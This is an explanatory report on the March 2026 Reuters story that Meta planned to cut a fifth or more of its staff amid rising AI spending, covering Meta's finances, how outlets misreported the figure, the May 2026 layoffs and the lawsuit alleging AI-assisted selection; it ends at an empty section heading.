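# The March 2026 Reuters report that Meta planned to cut a fifth of its staff as AI spending rose

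## Meta's staff and AI spending before the report

On 13 March 2026 the news agency Reuters reported that Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram, was planning layoffs that could affect a fifth of its staff or more. Three unnamed sources said the plan was meant to offset the cost of AI infrastructure and to prepare for employees getting more done with AI. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn printed the Reuters report as *Meta planning sweeping layoffs as AI costs mount* (2026). Meta called the report speculative. In May it cut about 10% of its staff, and it later called off a second round of layoffs planned for November.

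There are three competing explanations for these cuts: money saved on staff helps pay for AI, AI lets smaller teams do the same work, or AI is a convenient excuse for cuts with other causes. Judging between them requires some knowledge of how Meta makes its money, how it had cut staff before, and what it was spending on computers.

Mark Zuckerberg founded Meta as Facebook in 2004 and still runs it. It owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads, and by its own count 3.58 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day in December 2025. The apps are mostly free, and Meta makes its money by selling advertising on them. For 2025, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201.0 billion, of which $196.2 billion, nearly 98%, came from ads. A second division, Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, took in $2.2 billion and lost $19.2 billion. Even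 after that loss, the company made an operating profit of $83.3 billion, about 41% of revenue. Meta went into 2026 highly profitable and growing by more than a fifth a year, which was not the case the last time it made mass layoffs.

### Layoffs and rehiring, 2022 to 2025

Meta hired quickly until 2022. The company reported that its staff grew by 23% in 2021, to 71,970. By November 2022 it had around 87,000 employees, and that month it made the first sweeping job cuts in its history, according to the radio station Michigan Public (2022). It laid off more than 11,000 people, about 13% of its workforce.

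In *Mark Zuckerberg's Message to Meta Employees*, Zuckerberg (2022) attributed those cuts to a bad forecast. Online commerce had surged at the start of the pandemic, and he expected the change to be permanent, so he increased Meta's investments. Then online commerce returned to its earlier trend, the economy weakened, competitors took business, and Meta lost some of the data it used to target ads. Revenue was far lower than expected. The cuts affected recruiters disproportionately because Meta planned to hire fewer people.

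That message mentions AI twice, but not as a substitute for staff. Zuckerberg listed the AI system that recommends posts among the few areas that would get more of Meta's resources. He also described a review of infrastructure spending, including spending on AI, and expected Meta to keep its infrastructure advantage "while spending less". Three years later, Meta's infrastructure spending was rising.

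In March 2023, four months after the first cuts, Zuckerberg announced another 10,000 layoffs and closed 5,000 vacancies (Bove, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg's 'year of efficiency' now means another 10,000 layoffs*). Meta called the restructuring its "year of efficiency". The two rounds together came to roughly a quarter of the people Meta had employed in the autumn of 2022. The layoffs also had upfront costs. In the first round, departing employees in the United States got 16 weeks of base pay plus two weeks for every year of service. Meta recorded $1.14 billion of restructuring charges in the first three months of 2023.

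Meta's reported headcount at the end of a quarter can include employees who already know they are leaving, so a count published soon after a layoff may not fully reflect it. At the end of December 2022, about seven weeks after the November layoffs, Meta reported 86,482 employees, 20% more than a year before. Meta noted in a footnote that this figure still included most of the 11,000 people laid off. By the end of March 2023, nearly all of them had dropped out of the count, and headcount was 77,114.

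Meta's year-end headcount reached a low of 67,317 in December 2023, down 22% from a year earlier (Meta, 2024). Zuckerberg told investors that the leaner structure would be permanent, and Fortune (2024) suggested that this promise was part of the reason Meta's share price jumped by more than 21% after the results. That may be true, but Meta had also just reported quarterly revenue growth of 25% and announced its first regular dividend, so the size of the jump is weak evidence of how much investors valued the smaller staff.

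Meta started hiring again after the job cuts of 2022 and 2023. In September 2025 it had 78,450 employees, 8% more than a year before (Meta, 2025). By December it had 78,865, which was 11,548 more than two years earlier, so Meta had added back over half as many jobs as it had cut, although not necessarily the same kinds of jobs. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Susan Li, said that the past year's growth had come from hiring in advertising sales and related products, infrastructure, AI research, and regulation and compliance. On the same call, six weeks before the Reuters report, Li gave a cost forecast that allowed for more technical hires in 2026, particularly in AI.

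### How spending on AI reaches the accounts

Meta spends most of its AI money on data centres and the servers inside them. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure. Wages reduce a company's cash and profit at about the same time. Buying a server reduces cash when the company pays for it, but the company deducts the cost from profit in yearly instalments, called depreciation, over the time it expects to use the server.

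Suppose Meta buys a server for $5.5 million and expects it to last 5.5 years. The purchase reduces profit by $1 million a year for five years and by $500,000 in the sixth, but Meta pays the full $5.5 million upfront. Free cash flow, which is cash from running the business minus capital expenditure, therefore falls by $5.5 million in the year of purchase and is not reduced by the purchase in later years.

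Meta assumes that most of its servers and network equipment will remain useful for 5.5 years, the figure used in the example. It lengthened its estimate to that figure in January 2025 and expected the change to lower that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. If it had assumed five years for the server in the example, the yearly charge would have been $1.1 million, but the cash spent would have been the same. Free cash flow is therefore the better guide to what the building programme costs in a given year, because reported profit depends partly on a judgement about how quickly AI hardware ages.

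The two measures diverged in Meta's figures for 2024 and 2025. Meta counts repayments on certain long equipment leases as capital expenditure because such leases are in effect another way of buying the equipment. Its depreciation figure also includes amortisation, the equivalent charge for intangible assets.

| Meta, in billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from running the business | 91.3 | 115.8 |
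| Capital expenditure | 39.2 | 72.2 |
| Free cash flow | 52.1 | 43.6 |
| Depreciation and amortisation | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| Operating profit | 69.4 | 83.3 |

Capital expenditure rose by 84% in a year, but depreciation rose by only 20%. Operating profit increased, while free cash flow fell by $8.5 billion even though the business brought in far more cash than before. Depreciation lagged behind spending partly because Meta does not start to depreciate an asset until it puts it into service. At the end of 2025 the company had $50.5 billion of assets under construction, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, according to the copy of its accounts in edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure* (2026). Depreciation on those assets will reduce profits in 2026 and later years.

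In October 2025, Meta warned investors that its capital expenditure would grow by notably more dollars in 2026 than in 2025. On 28 January 2026, it forecast spending $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, 59% to 87% more than in 2025. The low end of that range is almost exactly the cash that Meta's business generated in 2025.

In its January forecast to investors, Meta also expected total expenses of $162 billion to $169 billion, up from $117.7 billion. These expenses include depreciation but not the purchase price of new servers. Meta expected more than half of the increase to come from infrastructure, which includes depreciation, the running costs of data centres, and computing power rented from other companies. The second-largest contributor would be employee pay, which was expected to rise because of technical hires.

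Meta was not in financial distress. It expected a higher operating profit in 2026 than in 2025, and it held $81.6 billion in cash and securities against $58.7 billion of long-term debt. Still, it had taken on about half of that debt in the last three months of 2025. On the January call, JPMorgan analyst Douglas Anmuth asked whether free cash flow would stay positive in 2026. Li replied that the business would generate enough cash to put Meta in a strong position to support the investment, but did not forecast free cash flow.

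### What the money was for

Part of the spending served the advertising business. AI models choose which posts and ads each person sees on Meta's apps, and larger models tend to choose better. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta doubled the number of processors it used to train its main ad-ranking model. By the company's own measurement, improvements to that model and a new design for learning from users' past behaviour raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5%. This gain helps explain why Meta wanted more computing power whether or not its newer AI projects succeeded. Li said that demand for computing inside the company was growing faster than supply and would probably exceed it for much of 2026.

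Meta's AI spending was partly an attempt to catch up with competitors. Its main product in generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images, had been a family of language models called Llama. In 2025, critics accused Meta of giving misleading results for early versions of Llama 4 on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Meta then abandoned the release of the largest version, Behemoth, which it had planned for that summer. Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding the AI programme around a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. "Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human ability, but Meta says it aims to build "personal superintelligence", an AI that knows its user's history, interests and relationships.

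To staff the group, Meta offered leading researchers huge pay packages, some worth hundreds of millions of dollars over four years, Dawn reported from the Reuters text. A few dozen packages of that size can noticeably raise a company's pay costs, so Meta's headcount is a poor guide to what it spends on staff. In mid-March 2026 Reuters described the performance of Avocado, a model the group was building, as below expectations. By April Meta had released the group's first model.

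According to Reuters, Meta also planned to invest $600 billion in data centres by 2028. If that sum refers to capital expenditure alone, Meta would have to spend an average of about $176 billion a year from 2026 to 2028, even if all of 2025's $72 billion counted towards the total. That is well above $135 billion, the top of its January forecast for 2026. The comparison is rough because the plan may include money from partners or other kinds of cost, but it suggests that Meta's executives did not expect spending to peak in 2026.

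Meta also wanted to use AI in its own work, especially agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent that gets a report of a software fault can search the code for the cause, write a repair, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, then pass the result to an engineer for review. Meta uses the word loosely, for shopping assistants inside its apps as well as for its engineers' coding tools, but the tools for staff are the ones relevant to the layoffs. Zuckerberg told investors in January that 2026 would be the year AI began to dramatically change how people at Meta work.

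## What Reuters reported on 13 March 2026 and how Meta answered

Six weeks after that call, on Friday 13 March, Reuters reported that many of Meta's employees might lose their jobs. Katie Paul, Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman wrote the article, *Exclusive-Meta planning sweeping layoffs as AI costs mount* (2026). Only its first three paragraphs, each one or two sentences long, rely on unnamed sources. The rest is Meta's reply and background, most of it already public.

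### The claims and their sources

| What Reuters reported | What Reuters cited |
|---|---|
| Layoffs could affect 20% or more of the company | Three unnamed people |
| Meta had set no date and had not settled the size | The same people |
| Top executives had told other senior leaders to start planning cuts | Two of the three |
| Meta had nearly 79,000 employees at the end of December | Meta's latest filing |
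| Meta planned to invest $600 billion in data centres by 2028 | Meta's own statement |
| Meta was spending at least $2 billion to buy Manus, a Chinese AI startup | Earlier Reuters reporting |
| Meta's new model, Avocado, was performing below expectations | No source |

Reuters had one fewer source for the instruction to start planning than for the 20% figure, but the instruction is the more telling claim because executives either gave it or did not. "Could affect 20% or more" describes only a possibility, so a smaller cut would not prove it wrong. The instruction also means that leaders outside the small group at the top of the company knew of the idea and were supposed to work out where to make the cuts.

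Reuters described the three people only as familiar with the matter. It said they spoke anonymously because they were not authorized to disclose the cuts, which suggests that they knew of them through their work. Reuters did not give their rank or say whether each had learned of the plan separately. If all three had seen the same presentation, their accounts would be good evidence that someone at Meta had proposed a figure of 20% or more, but weak evidence of how firmly Zuckerberg and other executives were committed to it.

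According to Reuters, Meta planned the cuts to offset its costly bets on AI infrastructure and to prepare for greater efficiency from "AI-assisted workers". These motives match two of the three competing explanations for the cuts. Reuters did not say which mattered more.

It is also slightly unclear whether the motives came from the sources or were context added by the reporters. They appear at the end of the opening sentence, after the words "told Reuters", in a clause that begins "as Meta seeks to". The background later in the article supports both motives only indirectly. It covers data centre plans that show Meta was spending heavily, and it quotes Zuckerberg's remark in January that work which used to need big teams could now be done by "a single very talented person". Neither proves that the spending or the belief led executives to plan layoffs.

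### "20% or more" and "up to 20%"

Reuters did not say how many jobs Meta might cut. Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, so a 20% cut would have meant about 15,800 jobs. A single cut of that size would have been larger, in both number and share, than the November 2022 layoffs, Meta's largest single round until then, but smaller than the two rounds of 2022 and 2023 combined. Reuters did not say whether Meta would make the cuts all at once.

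The December headcount was slightly out of date by March. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly planning to cut up to 20 percent* noted that Meta had already targeted about 1,000 jobs at Reality Labs earlier in the year. If the December count included all of those jobs, removing them would reduce the size of a 20% cut by only about 200 jobs. The way many outlets rewrote the percentage was a bigger source of error.

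Reuters wrote that Meta planned to cut "20% or more" of its staff, which is at least about 15,800 people. Changing this to "up to 20%" turns that minimum into a maximum. The changed wording would include a cut of 5%, about 3,900 people, which is far smaller than the plan Reuters described. It would also exclude a cut of 30%, nearly 23,700 people, which fits Reuters' wording.

When Meta cut about 10% of its staff in May, anyone who remembered the report as "up to 20%" could conclude that Meta had carried out the plan. By Reuters' wording, though, the May layoffs were at most half of what executives had been discussing, so the rest of the plan still needed explaining.

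The sources described a plan to cut at least 20% of Meta's staff, but Reuters did not predict that Meta would cut that many. The word "could" left room for a smaller cut, as did a later sentence in the same report, which began "If Meta settles on the 20% figure". Reuters (2026) was less careful in its 16 March follow-up about a rise in Meta's share price, where it summarised its earlier story as a report that Meta "plans to lay off 20% or more" of its workforce. In late March, Reuters' *Meta laying off hundreds of employees, source says* (2026) used "could affect" again.

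The "up to" version spread quickly. Engadget used "up to 20 percent" in its headline and "about 20 percent" in its text. SiliconANGLE's *Meta could lay off 20% of its staff* (2026) used "as much as 20%", and Techzine used "up to 20%", as did a photo caption in Fox Business's *Meta eyes massive 20% workforce cut*. Some outlets used both versions. Jungco (2026) wrote "20% or more" under the headline *Meta May Cut Up to 20% of Staff as AI Investments Accelerate*. Sherry (2026), in *Meta Plans ‘Sweeping Layoffs’ as AI Woes Mount* for the business magazine Inc., combined them into "up to 20 percent or more", which sets neither a minimum nor a maximum.

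The Fortune newsletter by Oreskovic (2026), *Meta layoffs could send shockwaves far beyond Silicon Valley*, kept the original wording of "20% or more" and put the number of workers affected at nearly 16,000. In the Reuters follow-up, Barton Crockett, an analyst at the brokerage Rosenblatt Securities, suggested that the cuts could exceed 20% if AI raised productivity enough. Crockett was commenting on what AI might make possible and did not claim to know Meta's plans.

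### Meta's reply

Meta spokesperson Andy Stone answered Reuters' questions with one sentence: "This is speculative reporting about theoretical approaches."

Stone's phrase "speculative reporting" criticizes the journalists, implying that they had presented guesses as news. "Theoretical approaches" implies that Meta had not committed itself to anything they described. The two phrases amount to a denial that Meta had decided on layoffs of this size. But Reuters had written that the date and size were still open, so Stone's description of the plan as theoretical is largely compatible with the report.

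The two accounts conflict mainly over how far the planning had gone. Reuters wrote that Meta "is planning" layoffs and that executives had told other leaders to prepare for them, which is more than a theoretical exercise, even if nobody had settled the final number. Stone did not dispute the 20% figure or the two motives, rule out layoffs, or say whether executives had given that instruction. If anything, the word "approaches" implies that people at Meta were discussing options.

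*Meta Shuts Down Rumors Mark Zuckerberg Sidelined Chief AI Officer Alexandr Wang* (Gairola, 2026) reports a much plainer denial from Stone four days earlier, when Stone called reports that Zuckerberg had sidelined Wang "Totally false". Stone could have been just as blunt about the Reuters story if nobody at Meta had been considering large layoffs, so the contrast is some evidence that the plan existed in some form. It is not strong evidence, because spokespeople often avoid flat denials about staffing. Once they have denied one false report, a refusal to deny the next one looks like a confirmation.

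Several outlets presented Stone's sentence as firmer than it was. Techzine's headline said Meta "denies" the rumours, although its article quoted only the words about speculative reporting. People Matters' *Meta denies report of 20% layoffs that could affect 15,000 jobs* used the same word. HRD's *Meta rumoured to be cutting 20% of workforce* reported that Meta had described the discussions as options, not firm decisions, which is a reasonable interpretation of "theoretical approaches" but not something Stone said. MediaPost's *Meta Reportedly Planning Major Layoffs, Could Impact 20% Of Its Workforce* stayed closer to his reply, reporting that Meta had neither confirmed nor denied the plans.

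### What other outlets added

Some retellings also changed the reasons for the layoffs. The Decoder's *Meta reportedly plans to cut up to 20 percent of its workforce* cited Reuters as saying that Meta's main goal was to offset infrastructure costs, but Reuters had not ranked the motives. Ammon News' *Meta reportedly considering layoffs that could affect 20% of the company*, reprinted from the technology site TechCrunch, added AI acquisitions and hiring to the costs that Meta might want to offset. It also described Meta as "considering" layoffs, where Reuters had written "planning".

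SiliconANGLE changed the second motive more seriously. Reuters had written about "AI-assisted workers", who are people, but SiliconANGLE wrote that Meta was preparing for "AI-powered autonomous workers", which are software. Its headline went further, saying Meta could replace many of the dismissed staff with AI workers. Both kinds of AI can reduce the number of people a company needs. But a company whose employees get more done with better tools may keep them and take on more work, while software that does a whole job on its own leaves less reason to keep the person who did it. Reuters had not reported that Meta had software capable of replacing a fifth of its staff. SiliconANGLE also dated the executives' instructions to "the last week", when Reuters had written only "recently".

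Sherry's article in Inc. presented the layoffs as a drastic measure after a key product disappointed. Reuters had mentioned the troubles of Llama 4 and Avocado as background, not as a reason for the cuts. In *Reuters* (2026), the technology blog Daring Fireball quoted the opening of the report accurately, then placed it beside a New York Times story that Meta was considering licensing Google's Gemini model because its own models lagged. None of Reuters' three sources linked the cuts to disappointing models in the published report, though money spent on such models might well put pressure on a company to save elsewhere.

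In the Fortune article *Mark Zuckerberg is poised to finish what Jack Dorsey started*, Roytburg (2026) wrote that Reuters had reported on the Friday that Meta was aiming for 50 employees per manager, against a usual 7 to 15. The Reuters report of 13 March contains no such target. Applying that ratio across the company would require Meta to remove most of its managers, which goes well beyond anything in the report.

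None of these outlets confirmed the layoff plan from its own sources, so the public evidence for it still came from the three people who had spoken to Reuters. Jungco referred to "reports from Reuters and CNBC", but CNBC was apparently following up the Reuters story. People Matters credited CNBC with obtaining Meta's reply to the Reuters report, and HRD cited CNBC on the share price. A Meta spokesperson gave Roytburg, who was writing for Fortune, the same sentence that Stone had given Reuters four days before.

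In August, Reuters published an investigation that drew on a different kind of evidence, internal Meta documents. The Bangladeshi site bdnews24 carried it as *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), and Klaric (2026) also discussed it in *The Pulse*.

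## The cuts Meta made after the report

Meta's first layoffs after the March report were small. Late that month Reuters reported, citing one source, that the company was laying off hundreds of employees in Reality Labs, recruiting and sales. The NPR report *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (Ruwitch, 2026) described a round of about 700 layoffs that Meta called "right-sizing" its investment in Reality Labs. Ruwitch dated this round to April, but it was probably the one Reuters had reported, since both involved Reality Labs and were roughly the same size.

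Meta had already laid off "thousands" of people in the United States and abroad by mid-April that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans to Cut 10% of Global Staff in May, Reuters Reports* (2026). That seems high, because the January cuts at Reality Labs and the spring round come to about 1,700 jobs, and Meta's headcount fell by only 879 in the first three months of the year, to 77,986. New hires offset some departures, so the headcount figure does not rule out more layoffs, but it shows no sign of a mass layoff before May.

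On 17 April Reuters, again citing unnamed people, reported that Meta would make a much bigger cut in late May, laying off 10% of its global workforce, or about 8,000 people, with further cuts in the second half of the year. In March its sources had given no date or settled size. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment on the April report, whereas Stone had dismissed the March one as speculative.

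Six days later, on 23 April, Meta confirmed the May layoffs in a memo to employees from Janelle Gale, its chief people officer. Bloomberg published the memo, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed it to NPR. Gale wrote that Meta would lay off about 8,000 people on 20 May and would not fill 6,000 open roles. She said the cuts would make Meta more efficient and help offset its other investments.

Gale acknowledged that the news "puts everyone in an uneasy state" but called confirming it "the best path forward, given the circumstances". Those circumstances probably included the Reuters report, from which employees had already learned the size and month of the cut. Meta did not notify the people it was laying off until May, so employees knew for nearly four weeks that about one in ten of them would lose their jobs, but not which ones.

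### The layoffs and reassignments of May

Meta made the cuts on 20 May. The employees it had selected lost access to its systems and stopped working that day, but they stayed on the payroll for at least two more months. Daniel Wiessner, covering a later lawsuit over the layoffs for Reuters, found in court filings that many would formally leave on 22 July and others later in July or in August. The first of those dates was 63 days after the cuts, and US federal law generally requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, which probably explains most of the delay.

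In the week of the layoffs, Meta moved about 7,000 other employees into AI roles, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which summarised the August Reuters investigation. That was about one in ten of the remaining staff. Meta later said it had moved thousands of employees to "priority work on several newly-established teams".

Some of that work was producing training data for AI models. Meta assigned engineers to write software puzzles, and many of them complained in internal posts that the work was rote. Such a puzzle usually consists of a programming problem and tests that check answers automatically. The model attempts the problem many times, and training makes the kinds of attempts that pass the tests more likely in future. The problem has to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, and the tests have to reject answers that only look right. Both are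 reasons to use experienced engineers, even if they find the work dull.

*Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026), a story by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, reported that some reassigned employees called their new tasks "mind-numbing". Those tasks were separate from the Model Capability Initiative, another way of collecting training data, although the story treats them as part of it. Under the initiative, which began in April, Meta recorded the clicks, keystrokes and browsing of employees in the United States so that AI agents could learn to use a computer as people do. Employees could be included without changing jobs. Meta suspended the recording on 22 June, after private conversations and performance data had become accessible to all staff.

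### Why the layoffs were 10% and not nearly 20%

Meta had nearly 79,000 employees at the end of 2025. The changes of April and May affected between a tenth and almost a fifth of that number, depending on what one counts besides the 8,000 layoffs.

| What the total includes | Number | Share of 78,865 employees |
|---|---|---|
| People laid off | 8,000 | 10% |
| People laid off and open roles left unfilled | 14,000 | 18% |
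| People laid off and people reassigned | 15,000 | 19% |

Only the 10% figure measures layoffs, which is what Reuters had written about. The two larger totals are close to the 20% in the March report, but they don't show that Meta carried out most of the plan.

The 6,000 open roles that Meta dropped were unfilled, so nobody lost a job, and the roles do not belong in a percentage of its 78,865 existing employees. Adding them to both the cuts and the headcount gives 14,000 out of about 84,900 filled and planned jobs, or 16.5%. This roughly measures how far Meta reduced its staffing plans, which affects its future wage bill.

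Counting vacancies would also distort comparisons with Meta's earlier layoffs. The usual total of 21,000 job cuts for 2022 and 2023 leaves out the 5,000 vacancies that the company closed in March 2023. Without vacancies, the May 2026 round was 8,000 job cuts, fewer than in either of the two earlier rounds.

Meta laid off or reassigned about 15,000 people, which is a fair measure of how many had their work disrupted. But the 7,000 who were reassigned stayed on the payroll, so moving them did not by itself reduce headcount or save wages. Some may have resigned because they disliked the new work, and they would appear in Meta's headcount as ordinary departures.

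The roughly 700 people laid off earlier in the spring belong in a count of layoffs after the March report. Including them raises the total to about 8,700, or 11% of Meta's staff.

### Headcount after the layoffs

At first, Meta's headcount figures barely reflected the May layoffs. Meta (2026) reported 75,472 employees at the end of June, 1% fewer than a year earlier. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this number still included the roughly 8,000 people being laid off, just as the count at the end of 2022 had included most of those laid off that November.

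Without those 8,000 people, the June figure would have been about 67,500. Meta expected most of them to drop out of the count by the end of September, when it had 66,775 employees, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by the US radio station WGAU.

| Date | Employees | Change over the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 78,865 | +415 |
| 31 March 2026 | 77,986 | −879 |
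| 30 June 2026 | 75,472 | −2,514 |
| 30 September 2026 | 66,775 | −8,697 |

The September figure was 15% lower than a year earlier, but that drop does not measure layoffs alone. Headcount also falls when Meta does not replace people who resign or whom it dismisses for poor performance. Between April and June, headcount fell by more than 2,500, even though it still included the 8,000 people laid off in May. The spring cuts can explain only about 700 of that drop. Most of the rest probably came from people whom Meta did not replace, which fits its decision to leave thousands of roles open.

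Meta's headcount fell by 12,090 from December to September. The May round accounts for about two-thirds of this drop. The smaller rounds earlier in the year account for up to 1,700 more, depending on how many of the people cut in January were still in the December count. That leaves at least 2,400 other departures that Meta did not offset by hiring, and slightly more if some people laid off in May were still on the payroll at the end of September.

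Meta therefore shrank by considerably more than the 10% it announced, even though Zuckerberg called off the second round. Its September headcount was about 540 below the 67,317 it reported for the end of 2023, after the "year of efficiency", so in nine months the company had reversed all of its net hiring from the previous two years. The people who left may not have done the same kind of work as those hired, however. Li had attributed the growth in 2025 to areas such as AI research and infrastructure, and the company-wide total does not show which of those teams shrank.

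### The lawsuit over how Meta chose people

On 13 July, nine days before the formal departures began, 26 of the employees sued Meta in federal court in Oakland, California. They alleged that Meta had used AI systems to choose whom to lay off, and that the systems disproportionately picked people who had taken medical, parental or family leave. Wiessner described the case as apparently the first against a major US company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs. The plaintiffs, who sued anonymously, include engineers, managers, researchers and designers, so the May round reached well beyond the recruiting and sales teams that Meta had cut earlier.

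The plaintiffs said they believed several systems had fed into a ranked list of people to dismiss. They named Metamate, an assistant built on a large language model, and a "second brain" that tracked employees' communications and documents. They also cited a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history, and dashboards showing how many tokens each employee used. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so an employee's token count roughly measures how much that person uses AI tools. The plaintiffs said performance reviews also depended partly on how far employees had adopted AI.

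According to the plaintiffs, these measures put anyone who takes leave at a disadvantage because they accumulate only while a person works. An engineer who spends three months of a six-month period on parental leave and works at the usual pace for the rest will show about half the usual activity. If a manager compares the totals without adjusting for the leave, that engineer will look like a poor performer. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta neither paused the systems during leave nor reviewed the results to correct for it. An employer could cause this problem without meaning to, and as easily with a simple spreadsheet as with AI.

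All 26 employees who sued had taken protected leave and had requested or received an accommodation for a disability. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, counted eight women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave, four men who had taken parental leave and one woman who had cared for a relative. Others had taken medical leave, including a man who said a manager had warned him that taking it would get him selected for the expected layoffs. If true, his allegation would mean that a person, rather than a badly designed score, had linked leave to dismissal.

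Meta responded that the claims "lack merit and are not based on facts" and that decisions about its workforce "were and are made by people, not AI". This clearly denies that software made the final choice, but it does not settle whether managers relied on scores produced by AI systems, which is closer to what the plaintiffs alleged. If managers did, their decisions could reproduce any bias in those scores.

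The public evidence for the plaintiffs' claim is thin. They are 26 of the about 8,000 people laid off, and because all of them had taken leave, their cases cannot show that Meta selected people who had taken leave more often than others. Showing that would require knowing how many employees had taken leave and what share of them Meta laid off. If Meta laid off about 10% of them, the same share as in the whole company, there would be no sign of a disproportionate effect. The Model Capability Initiative could also have played only a limited part, because it began in April and could have supplied at most seven weeks of keystroke data before the layoffs, although Meta may have had other records of employees' activity.

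Meta's employment agreements require workers to take disputes individually to private arbitration, where an arbitrator rules instead of a judge, so the court was never likely to decide whether Meta had discriminated. The agreements make a narrow exception for emergency court orders that stop one side from doing something irreversible. The plaintiffs used this exception to ask the court to halt their layoffs during arbitration. According to a Reuters analysis carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext, parties normally use the exception in disputes over trade secrets or the poaching of clients and employees.

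On 17 July the judge, William Orrick, refused to block the layoffs. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions" about the merits of their claims but had not shown irreparable harm, because an arbitrator could later compensate them for losses such as health insurance and unvested shares. Orrick thought the loss of immigration status might be different, according to the law firm Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. Four plaintiffs held work visas that Meta sponsored and would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Orrick ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected those four.

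The plaintiffs then sought a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that would have put them back in their jobs until arbitration ended. Meta argued that the order would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent for business operations", according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026). It also argued that the plaintiffs could get the same relief in the individual arbitrations they had already filed.

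At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said that he was unlikely to grant the injunction. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that the evidence so far had not persuaded him that the plaintiffs would probably win. This is consistent with his July order, because a claim can raise serious questions and still probably fail. Orrick also said that the plaintiffs could ask in arbitration for an independent audit of Meta's layoff decisions. The audit could supply the missing comparison between people who took leave and everyone else, but arbitration is usually confidential, so the result might never become public.

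## The view that job cuts help pay for AI

Meta's executives mostly gave financial reasons for the layoffs, while the lawsuit concerns how the company chose whom to lay off. Reuters had listed the financial motive first in March, reporting that Meta wanted to offset costly bets on AI infrastructure. Gale used the same verb in the April memo, telling employees that the layoffs would help "offset the other investments we're making". The match makes it a little more likely that Reuters took the motive from its sources rather than adding it as context, although "offset" is a common word in corporate finance.

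Gale called the layoffs "not an easy tradeoff" but did not name the other investments, as Business Insider's *Meta is laying off 10% of its entire staff next month* (2026) pointed out. A Bloomberg story carried by Fortune (2026) took the phrase as an allusion to AI spending. Li largely confirmed this reading six days later, on the 29 April earnings call (Meta, 2026). After discussing Meta's data centres and cloud contracts, Li said of the May layoffs that a leaner company would move faster while "helping to offset the substantial investments we're making".

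Zuckerberg stated this view most directly, at a meeting with employees on 30 April. He said Meta had two major cost centres, "compute infrastructure and people-oriented things", and that investing more in one left less capital for the other, so Meta needed to "take down the size of the company somewhat". According to Katie Paul, who co-wrote the March report, he added that getting employees to work more efficiently with AI tools was not driving the layoffs.

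Within eight days, three executives had given employees and investors much the same explanation. This is good evidence that Meta had settled on that explanation, but weaker evidence that it was the real reason for the cuts, because it suited both audiences. Investors who worry about AI spending like to hear about savings. Employees had just learned that their work would help train AI agents, and budget pressure was a less alarming explanation than being replaced by those agents.

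Tom's Hardware's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is cutting 8,000 jobs* described the layoffs as a way "to pay for AI infrastructure". Zuckerberg made the more modest claim that staff and AI infrastructure compete for the same capital, which can be true even if the savings from layoffs cover only a small part of the AI spending.

### Why Meta would cut pay before computing

Employee pay was the second-largest source of cost growth in Meta's January forecast, after infrastructure. Meta did not want to cut infrastructure spending, so pay was the next place to look for savings. Li said in April that the company had repeatedly underestimated how much computing it would need.

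Pay is also easier to reduce quickly. Once a server is in service, Meta has to record its depreciation even if it later regrets the purchase. Cloud deals and infrastructure purchase agreements also added $107 billion to Meta's contractual commitments in the first three months of 2026. Li told analysts that if Meta turned out to need less capacity, it could bring it online more slowly or spend less in later years. That would do little to reduce costs in 2026, whereas the layoffs began to shrink the payroll about three months after Meta announced them.

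Zuckerberg's argument works only if something limits Meta's total spending. Cash was not much of a limit, since Meta could borrow, but its profit forecast was a stronger one. In April and July, Meta repeated its January forecast that operating profit would be higher than in 2025. To meet that forecast, it had to cover each extra dollar of depreciation with revenue growth or savings elsewhere.

### How investors reacted

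Meta's shares rose on Monday 16 March, the first trading day after the report. Reuters (2026) put the gain at nearly 3%, with the shares trading at $629, while other accounts put it at just over 2%. Meta had about 2.56 billion shares, so the rise added very roughly $33 billion to $45 billion to the company's value.

Crockett, the Rosenblatt analyst, estimated that a 20% staff cut could save about $6 billion a year. If the report caused the whole rise, investors valued the news at five to eight years of those savings, which suggests that they expected the savings to last. One day's share price is weak evidence, though, and the report was not the only news about Meta that Monday. The company also agreed to spend up to $27 billion on cloud services from Nebius, which rents out computing power. It would take four and a half years of the estimated savings to cover the full $27 billion.

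Mark Shmulik, an analyst at Bernstein, also welcomed the report. He thought Meta was probably the best placed of the established companies to reorganise around AI, and pointed to the success of its restructuring after the pandemic. His reasoning is closer to the argument that AI lets smaller teams do the work than to the argument that job cuts help pay for AI.

But investors "flinched" when Meta raised its capital expenditure forecast on 29 April, Gerut (2026) wrote in *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast*. Meta had confirmed the layoffs six days earlier, so the prospect of saving on staff was evidently not enough to reassure them.

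In October, Meta's shares rose by more than 5% in after-hours trading, even though the company had just reported negative free cash flow. Gerut (2026) reports in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that investors were looking at revenue growth and the progress of Meta's new AI tools. These reactions suggest that investors cared more about what Meta spent on and earned from AI than about the size of its staff.

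### How much the layoffs save

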